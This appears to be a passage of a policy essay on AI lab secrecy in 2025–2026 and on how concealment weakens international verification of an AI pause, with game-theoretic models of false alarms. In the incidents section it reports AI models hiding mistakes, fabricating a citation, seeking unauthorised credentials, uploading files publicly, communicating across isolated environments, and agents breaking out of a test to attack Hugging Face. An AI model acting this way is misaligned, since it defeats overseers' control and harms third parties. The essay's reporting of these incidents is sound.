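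In 2025 two leading laboratories released models without promptly publishing model cards, the documents in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and took three weeks to publish a six-page card, although it had promised at an international summit to report such information (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

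Anthropic, by contrast, published test results in 2026 even for models it kept from the public. It gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, but on 7 April it published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's tests. In June it released another model in two forms: Fable 5 for everyone, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. A single system card covered both. Restricting access differs from keeping a model secret, because a rival can still read what the developer found. But the rival can't test the model for itself, so it has to take the developer's word for the results.

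Several cases from 2026 give some idea of how long developers have a model before outsiders hear about it.

| Model | Existed inside the company | Outsiders learned of it | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | By late March | Leak around the end of March; system card on 7 April | None; selected organisations only |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July | 14 August | None planned |
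| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training finished in August–September | 5 November | None by then |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training finished in September–October | 5 November | None by then |
| GPT-6 Astra | By mid-August at the latest | August | September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By early September | 8 September | None by late November |

A leak revealed Mythos before Anthropic announced it, according to thezvi's *AI #162*. Anthropic itself disclosed Model 2 in a risk report. The company described the model as more capable than Mythos 5, used it heavily for coding and generating data, and had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided the training dates and also revealed Models 3 and 4 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

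OpenAI warned about Astra's possible cyber capabilities weeks before releasing it. Five days after the release, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In October it published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model.

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 between two and six weeks after training finished, and Model 3 between five weeks and about three months after. These gaps are mostly shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed for the AI Futures Project, but they may make the companies look more open than they are. A developer can use early versions of a model before training ends. More importantly, outsiders can only measure the gap for models they have heard of, and a model that is still hidden might have the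 longest gap. METR also mentioned an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released, so the practice of holding models back began well before the present talk of an imminent breakthrough.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, data on training and computing, and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to censor non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive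 and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

They would have had trouble working out even the speed from products alone. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the released models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The results from internal models make that hard to believe.

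On 22 November OpenAI disclosed something that laboratories usually treat as a trade secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. The measure is

*log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

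Lower scores are better on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better.

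The figures included an unreleased OpenAI model. Pachocki admitted that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought that shared safety measures mattered more. But the measure leaves out a great deal. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly over those almost three years through later stages of training (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Microsoft soon published a comparable figure of 0.819 for one of its own models, using the same test with OpenAI's permission.

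Developers disclosed more about capability levels in 2026 than in 2025, but they may not continue to. On 24 November Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). They were worried about controlling the models, not about hiding them from China. If the companies did this and also stopped publishing test results, a rival could no longer track the models, whatever the companies' reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they worry about trade secrets (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

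### Inputs

Outsiders have long had to estimate how much computing goes into a frontier model. According to leaked data, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimated OpenAI's total at around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Disclosure improved in 2024, when several companies gave the Transparency Index their training figures, but by 2025 training compute was again among the topics on which companies were least open.

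In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were working on research and engineering inside the company at any time, and that safety monitoring took between 6% and 12% of its computing resources (Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*). A rival can learn little from that percentage unless it knows how much computing Anthropic has in total.

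Companies that sell shares to the public must also publish a prospectus describing their finances and main risks, so Anthropic's stock-market listing in the autumn gave investors and the public information that it would not otherwise have had to disclose. But securities law can also discourage disclosure. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may be unable to publish figures comparable to OpenAI's until a quiet period after the listing ends on 14 December. Releasing a new figure could also prompt awkward questions about why it was missing from the prospectus. Outsiders could not distinguish silence for these legal reasons from a strategic decision to say nothing.

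### Incidents and AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February, meaning that the model takes a task from a general request to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves the work. A company that wanted to hide that it was nearing a breakthrough would be unlikely to announce that its models were taking over the research. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company was preparing to sell shares, so it may have wanted investors to see it. Anthropic presented the figure as a reason for more outside scrutiny.

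That same week OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or worrying ways. The models had concealed mistakes, invented a citation, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be isolated. OpenAI also introduced a voluntary procedure for investigating and reporting such events. Earlier that month its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had told Axios that the company had no formal policy for this.

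These disclosures are better evidence of openness than the year's best-known incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. OpenAI had more choice about whether to disclose the six later incidents.

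Anthropic made a similar admission in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and it revised an earlier risk assessment as a result (rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). The report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months.

In November OpenAI announced that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model into line with the company's safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. This is close to a disclosure of compliance, which is the most useful kind of statement for mutual restraint, but a foreign government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

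### Laws that compel disclosure

Most of these disclosures were voluntary. In April 2026 the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Some other governments do require it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. This last duty matters most here because it applies to models the public may never have heard of. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

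The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Companies that signed the code of practice under the Act scored slightly higher on the 2025 Transparency Index than those that did not. They differed mostly on matters such as usage policies. Careful companies may also have been more willing to sign.

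Much of the information these laws require goes to officials in confidence, and California lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. Regulators in California or the EU might therefore learn much about an American model that the Chinese government would not. But the laws make it harder for a developer to hide a project from its own authorities, which would help if a future agreement made governments responsible for their companies.

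### Government restrictions

The clearest government intervention of 2026 limited access to models, not information about them. In June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concern about cyber attacks. The public knew that GPT-5.6 existed, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that similar concerns had blocked Fable earlier that month. Such delays lengthen the time between internal use and public release, even when the developer would prefer to release at once.

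Classifying AI research would go further. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. The United States has announced no such rule for AI research, but this is weak evidence that no AI research is classified, because a government that had classified a company's work would have little reason to announce it.

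The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information about the country's progress. If the report is right, the Chinese government was restricting information because of an AI rivalry, though this does not show that it thought a breakthrough was near.

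Chinese companies have nevertheless been among the main publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released such models in 2025, and an American laboratory could test them without the companies' permission. Their low scores on the Transparency Index show that a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about the data and computing used to build it. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model that year, but this was a single case, and the company may have wanted to charge for its best product. A general decline in open-weight releases by Chinese companies would be stronger evidence of growing secrecy, particularly if it included companies that earned little from their models.

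### Commerce, security or a nearby breakthrough

Commercial rivalry, fear of theft and a nearby breakthrough all give AI developers a reason to withhold their methods, so the decline in publishing since 2023 isn't enough to tell which reason explains it. Each reason would lead a company to hide different things besides its methods.

If competition alone explained the secrecy, companies should guard whatever makes them money, including harmless tricks for making a chatbot cheaper, while advertising what their models can do. Much of the record since GPT-4 fits this pattern. If fear of theft explained it, companies should hide details that would help a thief or an attacker, but they would have less reason to hide poor test results and could share more with vetted outsiders. If a nearby breakthrough explained it, each company should become more secretive as its own forecasts of the breakthrough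 move closer. It should also hide how capable its models are, and guard methods for automating AI research more strictly than other methods worth as much money.

Anthropic's redactions come closest to the last pattern, since they concern what is speeding up its research. But McCandlish gave a commercial reason for them as well as citing danger, and the material would have been valuable to competitors in any case. At OpenAI, by contrast, Pachocki published the company's figures partly because he thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A developer that expects a breakthrough and wants its rivals to slow down has a motive to reveal its progress.

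Dated internal rules would be much stronger evidence. For example, an AI company might have a written policy that restricted publication once a model could do a certain share of the research, much like Szilard's conditional request in 1939. Secrecy at a government laboratory with no customers would also be useful evidence, because commercial motives could not explain it. Anthropic's quiet period ends on 14 December, which will provide a smaller test. If the company then publishes figures comparable to OpenAI's, securities law probably explains its earlier silence.

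## How concealment makes a rival's conduct harder to read

A foreign government can try to find out what an American AI company is doing by reading its announcements, counting the chips it buys, photographing its building sites and trying to recruit its staff. Secrecy therefore makes the company's conduct harder to read only where it hides information that the government can't get from another source.

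### Where the information comes from

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres by how much help the watcher needs. National technical means, a state's own remote monitoring tools such as satellites and signal interception, need little or no help. Some other methods need the suspected state's permission, and the rest need rules about the chips. It also matters whether a method could reveal a hidden algorithmic advance, meaning a better way of training models.

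| Source | What it can reveal | Dependence on the rival's openness | Would it reveal a hidden algorithmic advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and releases | Methods, and what released models can do | Almost complete | Only if the rival releases a model that uses it |
| Staff movements | Which subjects are growing | Moderate | A hint at most |
| Chip purchases | The largest programme the rival could run | Low to moderate | No |
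| Power and construction | Where the big sites are, and their size | Low | No |
| Inspections | What the machines at known sites are doing | Complete | Only if inspectors may examine the code or the models |
| Insiders | Plans, capability levels, methods | Low, but insiders must be able to speak safely | Yes, if the insider knows of it |
| Espionage | Potentially anything | Low | Yes, if the spies reach the right team |

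A rival can test a released model for itself, but not one that is only deployed internally. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on relations with China that China would have to steal Claude Mythos Preview to find out what it can do. That is a little too strong, because Anthropic published its own test results, but a rival that doubts them has another reason to spy. Even a released model doesn't show how its maker achieved its performance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that people outside the leading companies have a poor understanding of how much better data, better algorithms and larger models each contribute to progress. A government that doesn't know why its rival's models are improving will have trouble predicting how good the next one will be.

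Scientists' job changes and absences from conferences can show that a company has become interested in a subject, though seldom what it has found. These signs will probably become less informative as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic could assign the 30,000 AI agents it reported in September to a new line of work without hiring or moving anyone.

Chip sellers keep records, but buyers may use intermediaries. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, which at roughly $30,000 a chip is fewer than 500 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts total smuggling far higher, at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with 90% confidence. (An H100-equivalent is AI hardware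 with the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Public records can therefore prove that smuggling happens and reveal some of the routes, but the high estimate of the quantity is still more than five times the low one.

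Large computing sites are easier to find than small ones, partly because they use so much power. If an H100-equivalent used about a kilowatt, including cooling, 500,000 of them would draw 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the physical size of large computing clusters makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That could change if developers no longer had to keep all their chips in one place. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a Google DeepMind method that lets separate groups of computers train one model together, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of an earlier version. DeepMind tested it on models with billions of weights, and the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with ten billion. Frontier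 models are much larger, so nobody has shown that scattered sites could train one, and the developer would still have to buy the chips.

Inspectors can learn what the machines at a site are doing, which a satellite photograph doesn't show. But they need the host's consent, and they may never hear of a site the host hasn't declared.

Insiders and spies can report what physical evidence misses, such as a small team's discovery of a much cheaper training method or a leadership's decision to cheat. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood the world with false and useless information. The article also warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents. Governments may therefore need human sources more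 but find them harder to run.

A rival can estimate the size of a programme from its chips, power and buildings without much cooperation. But it depends mostly on publications, insiders and spies to learn how good the best model is or whether someone has found a better method, and greater secrecy can restrict all of these sources.

### What a noisier signal costs

Suppose A combines everything it learns about B in a year into one number, which averages 0 if B complies and 1 if B cheats. Rumours, unrelated building work and mistakes by A's analysts will push each year's reading above or below the average. Assume this noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings spread) of 0.5. A raises the alarm when a reading exceeds 1, which is two standard deviations above the average for compliance.

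With its threshold at 1, A raises a false alarm in 2.3% of the years in which B complies. It detects 50% of violations, because the average reading when B cheats is also 1. If B becomes more secretive and the standard deviation doubles to 1, A can raise its threshold to 2, which keeps false alarms at 2.3% but reduces detection to 16%. Or it can leave the threshold at 1 and still detect half of all violations, but it will then raise a false alarm in 16% of the years in which B complies.

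If B cheats in one year out of twenty, the alarms also become much less reliable:

| Standard deviation | Threshold | False alarms | Detection | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 14% |

With the greater noise and the old threshold, about six alarms in seven are false.

Losing sources is one way the noise can double. Averaging several independent sources divides the noise by the square root of their number, so if four sources each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. If secrecy removes three of them, the standard deviation of A's estimate rises back to 1.

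A could recover its accuracy by waiting, but it would need four years of readings to be as sure as it used to be after one. That is far too slow if the response window is 14 months. Waiting also does not help if A makes the same mistake every year, for instance because it has misunderstood what a building is for.

Concealment can also shift the average reading without adding noise. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the threshold at 1. A cheat that hides its work well looks more like an honest party, and if its average reading falls from 1 to 0.5, detection drops from 50% to 16% while false alarms stay at 2.3%. Locking down computing clusters against thieves may also make an honest party look more like a cheat. If the average reading under compliance rises from 0 to 0.5, false alarms rise from 2.3% to 16% while detection stays at 50%.

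Hiding by cheats mainly leads to missed violations. Honest parties mainly cause false alarms when they hide, so the chance that a false suspicion ends restraint depends a good deal on how much they hide. A could raise its threshold once it realised that honest parties lock down their clusters too, but it would then miss more cheats.

### When a rival goes silent

When B's scientists stop publishing, A has to decide how much to worry about the silence itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that silence is a bad sign. In a simple example, sellers' goods range in quality from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. Each seller can prove the quality of its goods or say nothing, but can't lie. If all the sellers said nothing, buyers would pay for the average quality, 50, so every seller above 50 would do better to show proof.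 The goods of the sellers who were still silent would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would show proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by showing proof, and buyers assume the worst about anyone who is silent. By the same reasoning, if B were complying with a pause, it would prove it, so if B says nothing, it is probably cheating.

The argument depends on proof being free. Suppose proof costs each seller 20. A seller with goods of quality 40 would then net 20 by proving their quality. It would also get 20 by staying silent, because the goods of silent sellers range in quality from 0 to 40 and average 20. Everyone below 40 therefore stays silent, including many sellers whose goods are far from the worst. A state may likewise be deterred from offering proof because inspectors could learn its other secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this risk can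 be high enough to prevent a deal altogether. A state may also have no way to prove that it has no covert project, however much it is willing to reveal.

Once honest parties have reasons to be silent, the strength of the warning depends on how often they are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

*chance that B is cheating, given silence = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × h)*

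Here *p* is the prior, the probability A assigned to cheating before the silence, *c* is the share of cheats that go silent, and *h* is the share of honest parties that go silent. Suppose *c* is 90%.

| Prior | Honest parties that go silent | Chance of cheating if B goes silent | Chance of cheating if B keeps publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 70% | 6% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 36% | 12.5% |

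Silence raises A's suspicion of cheating from 5% to 32% if honest parties are rarely silent, but only to 6% if most of them are. When most honest parties are silent, a government that already gave cheating a 30% chance will move to 36%. Its analysts may feel that the silence has confirmed their fears, although they held nearly all of that suspicion beforehand.

Continued publication can still reassure A even when silence is barely evidence of cheating. In the last row, it lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating from 30% to 12.5%, because few cheats keep publishing. An honest B with a suspicious rival therefore benefits from continuing to publish. The benefit would shrink if more cheats kept publishing to appear honest.

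In AI, a rival can probably learn very little from silence about training methods, because most leading developers have withheld them for commercial reasons since 2023. Silence about capability levels would be more informative if it came from a company that had regularly published test results, as Anthropic did in 2026. Even then, A would have to rule out other explanations, such as the quiet period around a stock-market listing. Flerov's inference from the missing fission papers was stronger than most because physicists had been publishing so much on fission, but the war gave them other reasons to stop.

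### The dispute over observing superintelligence

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a threat of sabotage against any state that tries to gain dominance through superintelligence. It is a version of the threat that Barnett and Scher describe. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't observe one another's projects reliably enough for MAIM to work.

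His main objection is that states would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count, but new algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data may matter as much. American analysts who saw China stockpiling chips might think it was pulling ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud service, and the United States could then attack for no reason. The same analysts might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States could then fail to respond until China had superintelligence.

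Arnold also doubts that intelligence services could keep up. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rival understood its progress, especially if progress came in sudden bursts. There are at least a dozen American laboratories to watch, some with several sites, and others in Europe and China. Spies could provide some of the missing information, but a spy who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods. Each side would therefore have reason to treat the other's monitoring as an attempt to win the race, and to respond with more secrecy. It might also spread false information to appear further behind than it was.

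The two countries would not see each other's work equally well. Arnold thinks China has benefited from poor security at American companies, while Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies release open models, which partly offsets the United States' disadvantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that frontier AI is still quite exposed because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, which lets a well-resourced state obtain their information. They also expect more warning than Arnold does, writing that most projections put months or years between AI fully taking over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence.

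Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause states to escalate too early or by mistake. But they see this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, and say that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging states to discuss their limits and verify one another's conduct.

The visibility of data centres answers only part of Arnold's objection. It lets a rival find a project and perhaps destroy it, but it doesn't reveal whether the models inside are one year from superintelligence or five. Lax security answers more of the objection, since a spy inside the laboratory could find this out. However, developers have good reasons to improve their security, and Anthropic's restricted clusters suggest that some are doing so. If security tightens as models become more dangerous, rivals will lose this source of information about one another when they need it most.

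Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states could misread each other and act on the mistake, so both sides of the dispute agree on this risk. For mutual restraint, that concession matters more than whether MAIM would work. Nearly all of Arnold's objections apply to a pause that forbids algorithmic progress, but fewer apply to one that forbids only large training runs.

### How large a project could stay hidden

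*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, estimates what a cheat could hide. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to advance slowly because it has so little computing power.

Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that, if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, gives a similar figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they are in enormous data centres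 and the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia. He adds that a cheat using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040. TED-AI is roughly the level at which AI outperforms the best human experts. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. In the same comment, the author estimated a chance of about 50% that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040, and so seems to regard undetected cheating as one of the smaller dangers.

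These estimates assume that the United States carries out the plan competently and that both countries control the supply of new chips. They are very uncertain, and members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects. A reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* guessed that espionage would be over 70% likely to discover a covert project under a different plan, in which governments destroy the factories that make advanced chips.

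The smuggling figures are a reason for caution. Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is larger than the scenario's entire covert project, and more than half of those chips do not appear in the indictments and press reports Epoch examined. But the smugglers only had to evade export controls, not two governments jointly auditing the factories, and many of the chips may now be in ordinary data centres where inspectors could find them.

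A hidden algorithmic advance could make chip counts much less useful. *AI 2040* proposes letting computing power grow while restricting research on algorithms, because a covert project can copy a leaked algorithm but can't copy chips. One participant in the discussion asked what would happen if someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then break the deal in secret, on hardware too modest for the other to notice. One author replied to a similar worry that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses seem to have been rare. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research.

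DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shows how a fairly small project can catch a government off guard. The model shocked the financial markets, and Arnold quotes a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced computing power at barely 1%. That would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents if the world had about ten million at the time, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated. The covert project in *AI 2040* would have a quarter of DeepSeek's share, but about five times as many chips.

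Yet DeepSeek had openly described V3, the model on which it built R1, in a paper the month before. The paper put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2,788,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. As Gregory Allen explained in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, this covered only the final, successful run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Many commentators concluded from this figure that large numbers of advanced chips were no longer necessary, which Allen says is wrong. A government that made the same mistake during a pause might stop trusting chip counts, even though they were still good evidence of compliance.

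The AI Futures estimates are mostly about finding hidden chips. Even if American officials had located every chip that DeepSeek owned, they could still have been surprised by what it did with them. The DeepSeek case doesn't refute the estimates, though, because no agreement was in force, no inspectors were looking, and American agencies had less reason to watch the company than they would have to watch for treaty violations.

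## How poor signals and rising temptation together break restraint

Mutual restraint is at risk when B's gain from cheating exceeds its expected loss from discovery. A nearby breakthrough raises the gain and secrecy lowers the expected loss, so together they can break an agreement that would have survived either one. When signals are poor, even a small risk of discovery can keep B honest if it would gain little by cheating. Restraint can also survive a large temptation if A would probably catch B and B would then lose a great deal.

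### A simple repeated game

Economists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again. Suppose that A and B have agreed to a pause and that each decides every year whether to keep to it, on these assumptions:

- Restraint is worth *c* a year to each party. Racing is worth 0.
- A party that cheats while the other complies gains an extra *g* that year. This is its temptation.
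- At the end of the year both parties see the same alarm, or see that there was none. The chance of an alarm is *a* if both complied and *b* if one of them cheated.
- An alarm ends restraint for good.
- A payoff next year counts for *d* times as much as the same payoff now. This discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1, covers both impatience and the risk that the agreement ends for some unrelated reason.

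Let *V* be what restraint is worth to a party that complies, counting this year and all later ones. It receives *c* now. If there is no alarm, which has probability 1 − *a*, it faces the same prospect again next year. So *V* = *c* + *d*(1 − *a*)*V*, which gives

*V = c ÷ (1 − d(1 − a))*

Cheating for a year raises the chance of an alarm from *a* to *b*, and an alarm costs the cheat all future restraint, worth *dV*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

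*g ≤ d(b − a)V*

The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the agreement can withstand. False alarms lower this limit by narrowing the gap between *b* and *a*, so that an alarm depends less on what a party did. They also lower it by reducing *V*, because a party that expects to lose the agreement by accident has less to lose by cheating.

The values of *a* and *b* come from the alarm example in the discussion of noise, with an initial standard deviation of 0.5. With *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, restraint is worth about 14.0, and a party can resist a temptation of up to about 6.3. It would keep to the pause even if cheating immediately gained it as much as six years of restraint.

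| Signals | Threshold | False alarms (*a*) | Detection (*b*) | Value of restraint (*V*) | Bearable temptation | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 2.3% | 50% | 14.0 | 6.3 | 44 years |
| Doubled noise, old threshold | 1 | 16% | 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6 years |
| Doubled noise, old false-alarm rate | 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 14.0 | 1.8 | 44 years |
| Doubled noise, best threshold | 1.6 | 5.3% | 27% | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19 years |

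When the noise doubles, the parties can't recover much by moving the threshold. Even at the best threshold, the agreement holds only up to a temptation of 2.0, about a third of the previous limit. The original threshold of 1 was almost exactly the best for clear signals, so nearly all of the drop comes from the noise.

Secrecy by honest parties can harm deterrence as much as secrecy by cheats. If concealment by either group halves the gap between the average readings while the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the alarm is exactly as informative as it is with doubled noise, and the bearable temptation at the best threshold is again 2.0.

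Concealment breaks the agreement only when the temptation is in a middle range, here between 2.0 and 6.3. At 4, for example, the agreement holds with clear signals and fails with noisy ones. Below 2.0 it holds with either kind of signal, and above 6.3 it fails with either. Above 19 even perfect monitoring would not save it, because a party deciding today values the whole future of restraint at only 19.

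If the temptation is above the limit, the parties cheat or never sign, so restraint fails without any mistake. Below the limit, both comply, but a false alarm eventually ends restraint. Between honest parties, this takes 44 years on average with clear signals and about 19 with noisy signals at the best threshold. The chance that a false alarm ends the agreement during a ten-year pause is 21% with clear signals and 42% with noisy ones.

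### Expecting a worse phase

The analysis so far treats the temptation to race as the same every year, but the parties would expect it to grow near a breakthrough. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of a new phase in which the temptation is so large that no monitoring the parties could arrange would sustain restraint. Both would then race, so restraint would be worth nothing from that point on.

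This possibility weakens the agreement before the phase begins. Restraint now continues into next year only if there is no false alarm and the new phase has not started, so its value with clear signals falls from 14.0 to about 8.5. A cheat also loses less from an alarm, because the agreement might have ended anyway. The bearable temptation drops from 6.3 to about 3.6, even though current signals are as good as before and the current temptation is no larger. If noise also doubles, the bearable temptation is about 1.4 at the best threshold, less than a quarter of the original figure.

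If both sides knew exactly when the phase would begin, they would be even worse off. In the last year before it, neither would have any future restraint to lose, so both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back the year before either, and the same reasoning would rule out restraint in every earlier year, back to the present. When the date is uncertain, each side still has some future restraint to lose by cheating. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but the argument suggests that a shared belief in an imminent breakthrough could end a pause even if the breakthrough never came.

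### Breakdown when nobody doubts the rival

An alarm ends restraint in this game even though both parties complied, and A need not believe that B cheated. A classic model of cartels explains why.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. It sees only the market price, which also depends on demand. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or just that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

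No firm ever cheats in the solution to this model. Each firm can work out that the others wouldn't profit from cheating, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They start a price war anyway, because if they trusted one another and let low prices go unpunished, each firm would profit more by overproducing.

In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the price triggers a war in 2.5% of the weeks when the cartel is operating, and each war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year without any violation. These numbers roughly match Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter think fits their assumptions quite well. In this model, price wars help sustain the cartel, though observers had usually taken them as evidence that a cartel was collapsing.

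Under a pause, A could therefore resume its programme after an alarm while fully believing that B is innocent. B could not save the agreement by protesting its innocence, because A already accepts it. An outsider might wrongly attribute the collapse to a misunderstanding.

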